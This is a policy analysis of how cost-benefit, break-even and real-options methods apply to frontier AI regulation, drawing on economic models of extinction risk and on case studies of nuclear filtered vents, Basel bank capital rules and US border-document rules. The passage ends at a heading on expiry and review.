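Stephen Gibson chairs the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, which rates impact assessments. In a 2025 Harvard Kennedy School paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Winston Tang conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't easily fit AI rules, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be "near-existential". They consider break-even analysis, the precautionary principle and real options, and they think policymakers should err on the side of caution.

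A real option is a choice that someone can make later, when they know more. An oil company that buys drilling rights, for example, can wait to see the oil price before drilling. Gibson and Tang treat AI regulation as an investment with several such options, since a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon it. To use these options, officials have to monitor how the rules work and be willing to reopen their decisions. Gibson and Tang also suggest borrowing from environmental regulation, where analysts have standard measures of risk, and improving the reasoning about effects that nobody can quantify.

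*The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the same idea to argue against passing AI bills now. It is valuable for regulators to be able to choose between acting immediately and saving their authority until they have new information.

Which side is right depends on how much could be lost by waiting. Suppose a one-year study will show whether the yearly risk is 5% or 0.1%, and the two are equally likely. The government can introduce the £100 million testing rule now and repeal it if the risk proves low, or wait for the study. With a £30 billion loss at stake, acting now gains £50 million if the risk is high and loses £97 million if it is low, so waiting is better on average. With £1 trillion at stake, acting now gains £4.9 billion if the risk is high and breaks even if it is low, so the government should act now.

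The example assumes that the government can easily repeal the rule and that the study will produce a clear answer. The case for waiting is stronger if companies would have to build expensive facilities to comply, or if rules tend to stay in force long after anyone needs them. It is weaker if the study is likely to be inconclusive.

### How much risk is worth taking?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models how long people should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. In the model, people should stop when the extra growth is no longer worth the risk to their lives. That point eventually comes because life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

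The result depends heavily on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same satisfaction, however rich they are, while at 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling. With a coefficient of 1 and an extinction risk of 1% a year, people should use the AI for forty years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, a difference no impact assessment could reliably measure, they should never start, whichever coefficient applies.

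Jones also calculated the largest one-off extinction risk that people should accept in return for various benefits:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make much more difference than wealth once the coefficient is 2 or more. If AI halved the death rate, the average lifespan would rise from 100 to 200 years, and each person would be trading one risk of death for another. That is a serious argument against rules that would delay medical progress, but it holds only if the rule would in fact delay it and AI can extend lives that far.

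Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious answer. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. In their model, society should develop the technology only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Putting their growth rate and risk aversion into Jones's formula gives a limit of about 14%, fifty times as high. Changing the discount rate as well makes little difference, so the gap must come from other assumptions, such as the value assigned to survival. A minister who used either figure would be relying on the choice of model as much as on evidence.

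### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones's later model takes it for granted that companies will develop advanced AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income society should spend to make extinction less likely. He starts from these assumptions:

- There is a one-off 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
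- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American life is worth $10 million today.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old would have about thirty years left when the danger arrives. After discounting, that is about 120 times what an average person consumes in a year, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1.2 years of consumption. Since spending can remove only half of the risk, people should be willing to pay up to 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove that half.

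They should spend less than that if the spending does little to reduce the risk. In the full model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones notes that the US lost nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. He let the extinction risk vary from 0% to 2%, for instance, and the removable share from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Zero is the right answer when:

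effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. The first pound does the most good in this model, so if it isn't worth spending, no later pound is either. A cheap rule therefore needs evidence that it works, just as an expensive one does.

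The estimate is weakest on how much AI safety a given amount of money buys, because nobody has measured it. Jones chose a wide range of values and treated them all as equally likely. Both the 33% of runs with no spending and the 8.1% average partly reflect that choice.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other doubts in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned the comparison with Covid, where the deaths and the cost of preventing them were much clearer. He noted that the US spends only about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on dealing with climate change, which is easier to predict. He also asked whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals to reduce the risk would affect both. This matters for regulation because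 if a testing rule also delays a useful medicine, the cost of the delay belongs in C.

Lashkari also cites research that infers a coefficient of risk aversion between 0.3 and 0.8 from how the value people put on their lives rises with income. Jones uses 2 for his spending estimates. In his earlier model, coefficients of 1 or below make people willing to accept enormous risks for more consumption. Jones regards those results as unappealing and notes that economists usually work with higher values. Still, if the lower range were right, the case for caution in his earlier model would be much weaker.

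Growiec and Prettner estimate that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the danger is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. But their estimate is for eliminating the risk completely, so a rule that removes a tenth of it would be worth far less.

These models show that a risk of around 1% can justify large spending, even if we give no weight to distant generations, provided the spending effectively reduces the risk. They can't establish whether a government should pass a particular rule.

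### Broughel's objection

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, objects that such calculations make almost any cost look worth paying if the possible loss is large enough. In *Rules for Robots*, he compares this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a bigger fortune, until the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive.

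With the break-even formula, a large enough loss can justify a rule even when the risk is tiny. If the loss is the death of everyone in the UK, the £100 million testing rule passes when the yearly risk is only one in 140,000. Counting a thousand times as many people in future generations, without discounting, lowers that threshold to one in 140 million. Nobody can tell such probabilities from zero. In these cases, Broughel would put less weight on the calculation and ask for evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed rule would reduce it.

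He also warns that rules create their own risks. Golden rice could prevent deaths from vitamin A deficiency, but European restrictions on genetically modified crops helped delay it, by some estimates for as long as ten years. A pause in AI development might hold back careful companies while hostile states or terrorists continued. Large companies might shape a licensing system to keep out competitors.

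One can add this to the formula. If a rule removes a share r of the original risk but adds a new yearly risk, q, of an equally bad disaster, then:

net benefit = (p × r − q) × L − C

If the yearly risk of catastrophe (p) is 1% and a rule removes a tenth of it (r), the rule lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the rule also adds 0.1 percentage points of risk by some other route (q), it achieves nothing, however large the loss from a catastrophe (L) is. If q is higher than 0.1 points, a larger L makes the rule look worse. This is a better objection than the one about tiny probabilities, because supporters can't answer it by describing a bigger catastrophe. They have to show that the rule makes people safer overall.

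Broughel's own comparison of strategies is less convincing. He lists eight scenarios and finds that prevention is never clearly the best choice, while "resilience", which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with problems, is best in four. But in one of those four, human-level AI is impossible, in another it is harmless, and in the other two prevention can't work. In the remaining four, where a government has a real decision to make, he allows for either strategy.

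The charge of Pascal's mugging also fits some arguments for AI rules much better than others. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spread evenly over fifty years, 5% is about 0.1% a year, which is the break-even probability for a loss of only £1 trillion. Surveys like this are weak evidence. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect them, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. But a 0.1% yearly risk is well within the range that governments deal with in other areas, and the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

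Broughel's demand for evidence is reasonable, but officials can't wait for evidence from a disaster that might happen only once, such as human extinction. They can look for warning signs, such as tests showing that a model helps people make weapons. Broughel largely accepts this. He thinks strict rules can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and he would support restrictions on software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. On that risk, he and supporters of testing disagree mostly about how much evidence is enough.

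### Planning for the worst case

Cass Sunstein, whom Broughel cites as a critic of the precautionary principle, has also defended a narrow form of precaution. In a 2020 article and his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, he examined the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this is usually a poor way to regulate, because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome may be.

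Sunstein makes an exception for cases where regulators can't assign probabilities at all and the worst outcome is catastrophic. Maximin can then be sensible, as long as avoiding the catastrophe doesn't cost too much or require giving up very large benefits. He adds that new technologies may also bring "miracles", which deserve attention for the same reason as worst cases. The longer lives in Jones's model are an example.

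Strictly applied, maximin favours doing nothing over adopting the testing rule. The rule removes only a tenth of the risk, so the worst outcome without it is a catastrophe, and the worst outcome with it is a catastrophe plus a bill for £100 million. Maximin can support a measure that makes the catastrophe impossible, such as an effective worldwide ban, but not one that only makes it less likely, as nearly every realistic AI rule would.

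Lashkari suggests a version that avoids this problem. Officials set a range of plausible probabilities, work out each option's expected result under the least favourable probability in that range, and choose the option with the best result. Suppose the plausible yearly risk of a £1 trillion loss runs from 0.01% to 1%. At 1%, the least favourable figure, the testing rule prevents an expected loss of £1 billion at a cost of £100 million, so it passes easily.

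With this method, officials only have to agree on the highest risk they consider plausible, which may be easier than agreeing on a best guess. But it gives a lot of power to whoever sets the range. If they put the top at 0.05% instead of 1%, the rule prevents an expected loss of only £50 million and fails the test.

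## What happened when regulators assessed other rare disasters?

Regulators of nuclear power, banking and border security have had to decide how much to spend on preventing rare, very costly disasters. American nuclear regulators rejected an expensive filter that their own staff had recommended. Banking regulators used a calculation to defend much stricter rules. Homeland-security officials calculated how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost, but seldom assessed whether it was likely to do so.

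### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Pressure built up inside the containments, the structures meant to keep radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Operators struggled to open the vents, the containments failed, and hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings. The US had 31 reactors with similar containments. A year after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered their owners to install vents that would reliably release pressure before a core melted.

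Once a core has melted, opening a vent also releases radioactive material. In November 2012 NRC staff compared ways to deal with this in *Evaluation of Options*. A stronger vent that would still work after a meltdown would cost about $2 million per reactor. Adding a filter to catch most of the radioactive material would raise the cost to about $15 million.

The staff assumed that each reactor would have an accident of the relevant kind once in 50,000 years. With 31 reactors running for another 25 years on average, that is roughly a 1.5% chance of at least one accident. They measured the effect on public health in person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, and valued each one avoided at $2,000. After allowing for how unlikely an accident was, they expected the filtered vent to avoid 8.2 person-rem per reactor per year. With a 3% discount rate over 25 years, the health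 benefit per reactor is:

8.2 × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ $290,000

The other benefits follow the same method. In thousands of dollars per reactor:

| | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 |
| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 |
| Property at the plant | 268 | 430 |
| Total cost | 2,027 | 16,127 |
| Net benefit | −1,250 | −14,788 |
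| Net benefit if accidents are ten times as likely | 5,743 | −2,737 |

The filtered vent would break even only if accidents were about twelve times as likely as the staff assumed, or roughly one in 4,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 2,900 reactor-years, which is often enough for the filter to break even. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate is one in 4,800, which is not. This is a crude test, because Chernobyl had a very different design and a filter wouldn't help in every meltdown. But both rates are far higher than the staff's one in 50,000, which came from engineering models and judgement.

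The size of the damage was also uncertain. In one of the staff's main scenarios, an accident caused $850 million of property damage outside the plant. In a more pessimistic simulation, the total economic cost was $33 billion, which would raise the filter's property benefit from $0.6 million to $11.6 million per reactor. Even that would not be enough on its own to justify the filter. Some outsiders also thought a filter could cost two or three times the staff's estimate.

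The staff nevertheless recommended the filter because of eleven factors they had not been able to quantify. An earlier study of one American plant had found about a 75% chance that the containment would fail if the core melted. Operators would hesitate less to open a vent if they knew a filter would catch most of the radioactive material. Most countries with such reactors had fitted filters or planned to. The calculation also left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, as had happened at Fukushima.

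Some of these factors are reasons to think the numbers were too low. For example, accidents at several reactors at once would raise the expected damage, and the staff had already tested much higher accident rates. Counting the same doubt both in the figures and as a separate factor would overstate the case for the filter. The point about operators is different because the calculation didn't cover how people behave under pressure.

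### From a recommendation to no rule

Before deciding, the NRC commissioners asked the staff for earlier cases in which such factors had outweighed unfavourable figures. On 19 March 2013, the commissioners ordered the stronger vents but not the filters (NRC, 2013). They gave the staff a year to prepare the technical basis for a rule on filtering. The final rule was due by March 2017, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the industry's trade body welcomed the plan.

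The stronger vents had also failed the cost-benefit test, by $1.25 million per reactor. The commissioners were therefore willing to accept a small shortfall, but not one of nearly $15 million.

By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds about filters. In the NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015), they reported that a more detailed model gave a lower rate of core damage from a long loss of power. They had also found that pumping water onto a melted core would prevent many containment failures. A filter does nothing if the core melts through the containment wall, because the radioactive material then bypasses the vent. Plant owners already planned to add water as part of their response to the 2013 order. The staff proposed a rule that would require them to do this but would not require filters.

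The commissioners did not want that rule either and ended the work on 19 August 2015, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers*. Senator Markey had campaigned for filters, and his office (2015) complained that the commissioners had voted 3–1 against even asking for public comment. The 2013 order stayed in force. That same month, the commissioners declined to require plans for coping with a core-melt accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists said in *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015) that this ignored a key lesson of Fukushima.

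The filter decision meets the test for substitution. The staff had drafted an order, but the commissioners chose more analysis and remained free to drop the resulting rule. The analysis was still useful, because it showed that a filter does not protect against every kind of containment failure.

The choice of which harms to count mattered as much as the accident rate. To decide whether a new requirement was justified, the NRC staff compared the risk with safety goals that limit a nearby resident's chance of dying from radiation. Even without filters, the cancer risk was less than a tenth of the limit, partly because the model gave people time to leave. Abandoned land does not count towards those goals, although it was one of the main harms at Fukushima, where the accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes but killed nobody through acute radiation sickness. The staff acknowledged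 that filters would reduce the area of uninhabitable land. Most other countries that required filters had treated the reduction in radioactive releases as reason enough.

### The Basel Committee's sums on bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders stand to lose before anyone else does. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Many banks had too little capital when the 2008 financial crisis came, and governments had to rescue them. In September 2009, G20 leaders promised new international capital rules by the end of 2010.

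In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, warned that the planned banking reforms would leave output in the US, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on common standards for banks, published its own estimates that August.

The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) estimated from historical data that a typical country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, or a 4–5% chance in any one year. The cost of a crisis depends on whether the economy returns to its old path. If it does, the losses add up to about 19% of one year's GDP. The middle estimate, which assumes some permanent damage, was 63%, and the estimate was 158% in studies that found large permanent damage.

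The Committee then used several models to estimate how much capital reduces the risk. Raising the ratio from 7% to 8% lowered the chance of a crisis from 4.6% to 3.0% a year. With the middle cost estimate, that is worth 1.6% × 63%, or about 1% of GDP every year. On the other side, banks would charge borrowers more to cover the cost of the extra capital, and the Committee estimated that this would reduce output by 0.09%. Each further point costs the same but prevents fewer crises:

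| Rise in capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Benefit if a crisis costs 63% of GDP | Benefit if it costs 19% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 4.6% to 3.0% | 1.01% of GDP | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| 8% to 9% | 3.0% to 1.9% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| 9% to 10% | 1.9% to 1.4% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| 10% to 11% | 1.4% to 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.08% | 0.09% |

The link between capital and crises is the least certain part, because it relies on models fitted to few crises. But with the middle cost estimate, the first extra percentage point of capital would still break even if it prevented only an eleventh as many crises as the models predicted. The filtered vent, by contrast, needed benefits twelve times as large to break even.

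### How the study helped, and what came later

In the BIS's *Assessment of the macroeconomic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), the Committee and its partner, the Financial Stability Board, described the work as an input to setting the new standards. Regulators also used it in public against the banks' forecasts, as American Banker's *Reports Dispute Claims New Basel Standards Will Hurt Economy* (2010) reported. A companion study covered the years in which banks would be building up capital, but it considered only the costs, according to G24 (2010), a policy brief from a group of developing countries. The companion study found that each extra point, phased in over four years, would lower output by at most about 0.2%. The banks' 3% covered a wider set of reforms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is still large.

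Less than four weeks after the studies appeared, central bank governors and regulators agreed that banks should hold common equity, the strongest form of capital, worth 7% of their risk-weighted assets. The old minimum was 2%, under a looser definition of common equity. The study probably didn't cause the increase, because the G20 had already promised one, but it made the banks' warnings easier to answer. The regulators required less capital than the study's figures supported, since the estimated benefits of extra capital exceeded the costs well beyond 7%. Some of the largest banks later had to hold more, and banks had until 2019 to comply in full.

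Later research mostly supported a higher ratio but disagreed about how much higher. Angelini, Clerc and colleagues (2015), in *Basel III*, found that the reform's costs were well below its estimated benefits, but they took the benefits from the 2010 study and so checked only the costs. David Miles and two colleagues at the Bank of England put the best ratio at around 20% in 2013. A 2017 Federal Reserve paper put it at 13–26%. Other Bank of England researchers estimated only 10–14% in 2015, largely because they assumed that new powers to wind up failing banks would make crises rarer and less damaging.

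### Documents at the border

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had to assess security rules without knowing how likely another attack was. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* describes such rules as largely exempt from the analysis required of other major rules, partly because of this uncertainty. When the Department of Homeland Security did assess them, it used break-even analysis.

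In 2004, Congress ordered a rule requiring passports or similar documents from people who entered the US by land from Canada, Mexico and nearby countries. Before it took effect, many Americans and Canadians could cross by showing a driving licence or stating their citizenship. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, concluded that the available data and methods could not support an estimate of the rule's benefits. They instead calculated how much of the total terrorism risk the rule would have to remove to justify its costs.

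They took the risk from a model built for insurers. Depending on how one values deaths and injuries, the model implied that terrorism would cost the US an average of $2.7–5.2 billion a year. The rule's cost works out at about $350 million a year, so the share of the risk it had to remove was:

$0.35bn ÷ $5.2bn ≈ 7%, or $0.35bn ÷ $2.7bn ≈ 13%

The rule had to remove 14–26% of the risk if the true risk was half the estimate, but only 3.5–6.6% if it was twice the estimate.

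These figures are useful only if somebody can judge whether checking documents at land borders would prevent 7% of the losses from terrorism. The best-known case offers little evidence that it would. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, arrived by ferry from Canada with explosives in his car. He had a Canadian passport obtained by fraud, and a customs inspector stopped him because he seemed nervous. Better documents might deter other attackers or give inspectors more time for people like Ressam, but the break-even figure is not evidence that they would. The rule took effect in June 2009.

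John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, thought this gap was typical. Writing for Nieman Watchdog, they argued that the department focused on the consequences of an attack and largely ignored how likely it was and how much a measure would reduce the risk. A break-even threshold then cannot show whether a measure is worthwhile, because nobody compares it with a plausible probability. Schneier (2011), in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, quotes their term for this, "probability neglect".

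Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, made the comparison themselves for the whole increase in domestic security spending since 2001, about $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk, and considered attacks like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010, which might have done $100 million of damage:

$75bn ÷ (0.45 × $0.1bn) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

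The spending would be worthwhile only if there would otherwise be more than four such attacks a day. For attacks causing losses of $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September, the threshold is one every fourteen months. For losses of $5 trillion, perhaps from a nuclear weapon in a large city, it is one every thirty years. The first two thresholds are far above anything the US has experienced. The third is harder to dismiss, although it assumes that airport screening and police grants would remove 45% of the nuclear risk too. Security officials could also reply that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart's criticism would still apply, because officials who believe this should say how many attacks they think they have prevented.

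### How similar is frontier AI?

The Basel Committee had the best data because many countries had suffered banking crises that economists could count. The NRC's staff had very few meltdowns to count, but they could estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Terrorism had a long record, but it was a poor guide to future attacks because attackers change their methods when defences change. Analysts of frontier AI have none of this evidence, and people who misuse AI can change their methods just as terrorists do.

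The burden of proof also differed. The NRC can order a safety measure regardless of cost if it is needed for "adequate protection" of the public. The staff did not claim that the filter met this standard, so they had to show that it was a substantial improvement and worth its price. In banking, the G20's promise limited the argument to how much capital to add, and banks had to explain why the increase should be small. Congress had already decided on the border rule, so officials did not have to prove that it would stop any attacks. A frontier AI rule could start from any of these positions, depending on what the legislature has said. If a regulator has to prove that the benefits exceed the costs, as the NRC's staff had to, uncertainty about the probability of a disaster will count against the rule.

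All three efforts followed a disaster, so they are poor evidence on whether regulators can act before one. A disaster also did not guarantee a strict rule. Fukushima was in another country, and more than four years had passed when the commissioners finally dropped filters. The Basel agreement came two years after the crisis, while governments were still paying for it. Frontier AI has had worrying incidents but no comparable catastrophe, and a catastrophe abroad might move a government less than one at home.

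Two of the NRC's difficulties could easily recur with AI. The first is deciding which harms to count. If an AI regulator's threshold counted only deaths, a rule that mainly prevented long failures of payment systems would look nearly worthless, as the filter did when abandoned land did not count. The second is accounting for accidents that happen together. Thousands of organisations may use the same model, so one flaw could cause failures in many places on the same day. An assessment that treated each user separately would underestimate the damage.

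The Basel method is harder to copy. Regulators can estimate the effect of raising a capital ratio by one point because they have data on banks with more and less capital. Nobody has similar data on how much an extra month of testing reduces the risk from an AI model. An AI regulator could still publish an estimate of the cost, as the Committee did and the regulators in the MetLife case refused to do. But capital absorbs a bank's losses whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or something nobody foresaw, while a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons won't reveal whether it can break into a power grid.

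## How could an assessment inform a decision without stalling it?

The American camera rule stalled while officials reviewed its analysis, and Britain's copyright studies led to no rule because nobody had to act on them. Governments can guard against both problems when they order an assessment. They have tried several of the methods described here, though rarely on risks like those of frontier AI. Some of these methods have bad side effects.

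### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline alone does little to speed up a late study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), several studies have found that US agencies miss deadlines set by Congress much more often than they meet them. On average, a deadline brings a rule forward by only a few months. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, which covers American rules with such deadlines from 1995 to 2012, notes that agencies sometimes never issue the rule. People harmed by the delay can sue, and some courts will routinely order the agency to act, but a court can't tell the agency what the rule should be.

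A default, which Americans call a "hammer", sets what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the EPA did not regulate them in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would take effect as final rules after 24 months if the agency had not completed the final versions by then. Another law withheld part of certain offices' budgets until an agency issued its rule.

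A default changes who benefits from delay. When a late study means no rule, opponents of the rule gain from every extra month. Under the 1984 law, waste companies would have faced a ban if the EPA had missed its deadline, so they had good reason to want the agency to finish. But people who prefer the default to any likely rule may try to slow the study, so a default probably works best when neither side likes it much.

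The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective, but it also describes a case study in which an agency rushed to avoid one. The agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific questions.

A default might also entrench a bad rule, because legislators write it before seeing the analysis, and rules are hard to remove once companies and officials have organised around them. The food-label law reduced this risk by using a rule that the agency's own experts had drafted. A government can reduce it further by making the default narrow and having it expire after a year. A law that sets no default carries a similar risk, because having no rule becomes the default, and that can also last for decades.

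### Do deadlines spoil the analysis?

Some of the best evidence that deadlines can weaken a review comes from the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new medicines to deadlines set by Congress. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadline, and that those medicines had more safety problems later. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes an earlier study in which 14% of the 97 drugs approved within two months of the deadline went on to have severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. Daniel Carpenter, who worked on both studies, said it was impossible to know whether the deadlines had caused the problems in any particular case.

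Deadlines seem to affect the analysis of rules too. In *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, Porat describes a study that scored about ten years of EPA assessments and found that they were better when the agency and the White House reviewers had more time. Another study found that the White House spent less time reviewing rules with deadlines.

The objection is therefore sound, but a better assessment is useful only if the agency hasn't already chosen the rule. The Food and Drug Administration also had to approve or reject each drug, whereas a government short of time can often adopt a smaller or temporary rule that needs less evidence.

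Legislators could also allow one extension of fixed length, with a published explanation. The camera law proved too lenient because it let the department extend its deadline whenever it notified Congress.

### A decision with reasons

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended changes to how the Department of the Interior assesses the environmental effects of offshore drilling. The department began a review in October 2011 and then did nothing more. When campaigners sued, a court held that it couldn't force the department to decide, even after more than six years. The law required the department to keep reviewing its procedures and revise them "as necessary".

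A better law would require the minister to adopt, change or reject the proposed rule within, say, 60 days of the study's due date, and to publish the reasons. In Britain's copyright dispute, ministers would have had to accept or reject the disclosure duty that the Lords had voted for, and they would probably have rejected it. A duty to give reasons can't make a government adopt a rule it opposes, but it makes clear who rejected the rule. The duty would be more useful if ministers who reject a rule for lack of evidence also had to say what evidence would change their minds. Sunak and Starmer never said this about AI rules.

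In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie studied 126 major American rules and found that courts were less likely to strike down those with better analyses, but only if the agency had explained how it used the analysis. Explaining also seemed to attract closer scrutiny from judges, so agencies with poor analyses had good reason not to explain, which is a reason to make the explanation compulsory.

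### What does waiting cost?

An assessment usually compares a rule with no rule, although the real choice is often between acting now and acting next year. It could include a line for the cost of waiting. Using the terms of the break-even formula, the simplest version is:

cost of a month's delay = (p × r × L − C) / 12

The £100 million testing rule removes a tenth of the risk of disaster. If that risk is 1% a year and the disaster would cost £1 trillion, each month's delay costs £75 million, so a year-long study has to improve the decision by £900 million to be worth the wait. If the disaster would instead cost £30 billion, the rule costs more than it prevents, so each month's delay saves nearly £6 million.

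This line wouldn't always help supporters of a rule. The camera rule spent nineteen months at OIRA. Using the final rule's yearly figures, that delay very roughly led to 20 more deaths and saved $900 million in compliance costs. The benefits the department could price, including preventing those deaths, came to at most about $630 million over the same period. On the priced effects alone, waiting was the better choice. But reviewers would have had to report the deaths alongside the savings and say whether the harms they couldn't price made up the difference.

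The formula leaves out what officials learn by waiting, which may justify a delay, and what they fail to learn because they waited. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of sharing information. Reporting rules are also one of the main ways a government can learn about AI, so postponing one until the government understands AI better slows that learning.

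### How much analysis does a rule need?

How long an assessment takes should depend partly on how easily the government could undo the rule. If ministers repeal a duty to submit reports, companies have lost some staff time, but they cannot recover most of what they spent on special data centres that a repealed rule made them build. The reporting rule could reasonably go ahead after a few weeks' analysis, and the data centre rule after many months. Officials should also consider whether the harm the rule is meant to prevent is reversible, since a month's delay matters more when nobody can repair the damage.

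Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and start with rules that gather information, because these impose little burden and will make later rules better. Their example is the US Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule, which AI companies suggested changes to but did not oppose in principle. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The department's estimate was higher, but still very small for companies of this size.

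They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for transformative AI, because a measure with even a 5% chance of helping would be worth many times its cost. This argument is much less convincing, because Broughel's objection to arguments from very large stakes applies to it.

Repeals and postponements need the same kind of assessment as new rules, including an estimate of the protection that people would lose. The main drawback is that bad rules could stay in force longer. Matching the depth of the analysis to the decision also helps here, since a government can drop a pointless form after a page of reasoning and restore it later if necessary.

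The most serious objection to lighter scrutiny is that it favours whoever is in power. A government will tend to call its own proposals small, urgent or easy to reverse. The European Commission could do this under its exception for urgency, which is undefined. An outside reviewer could instead decide which proposals qualify for lighter scrutiny, using conditions fixed in advance. A proposal might qualify if it costs less than £10 million a year, requires no large investment and expires within four years. Ministers could not make the rule permanent without a full assessment, and the same conditions would apply to repeals.

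These conditions would restrain officials more than politicians. A British government with a large majority can legislate around its own procedures, and an American president can revoke the orders that created them. The conditions would at least make it obvious when a government broke them.

### Powers now, details later

Legislators can avoid a long argument over details by giving regulators the power to set them. This suits AI because technical definitions go out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model and reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. The law would have missed this important competitor, and changing the threshold would have taken another bill. Winter and Bullock conclude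 that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025, which is too strong, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research and the largest American models would still have been covered.

An earlier version of SB 1047 had a definition that regulators could update more easily. Legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. A compromise would let regulators change the threshold but forbid them to apply the law to companies below a certain size.

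Enabling powers have two weaknesses. Legislators may approve one before anybody can estimate its costs, as with Britain's AI clause. The government may also never use the power, which can then take the place of a rule just as a study can. In one American case, campaigners complained that the fisheries service had failed to protect river herring. An appeals court rejected the claim because the law allowed the government to draw up a plan but did not require it.

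An Act can deal with both weaknesses. It can define which companies and which kinds of duty the power covers, set a ceiling on costs, and require the first regulations by a fixed date. Each set of regulations would then need only a narrow assessment. For example, officials choosing a new reporting threshold would compare a few options without having to reconsider whether companies should report at all.

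### Expiry and review

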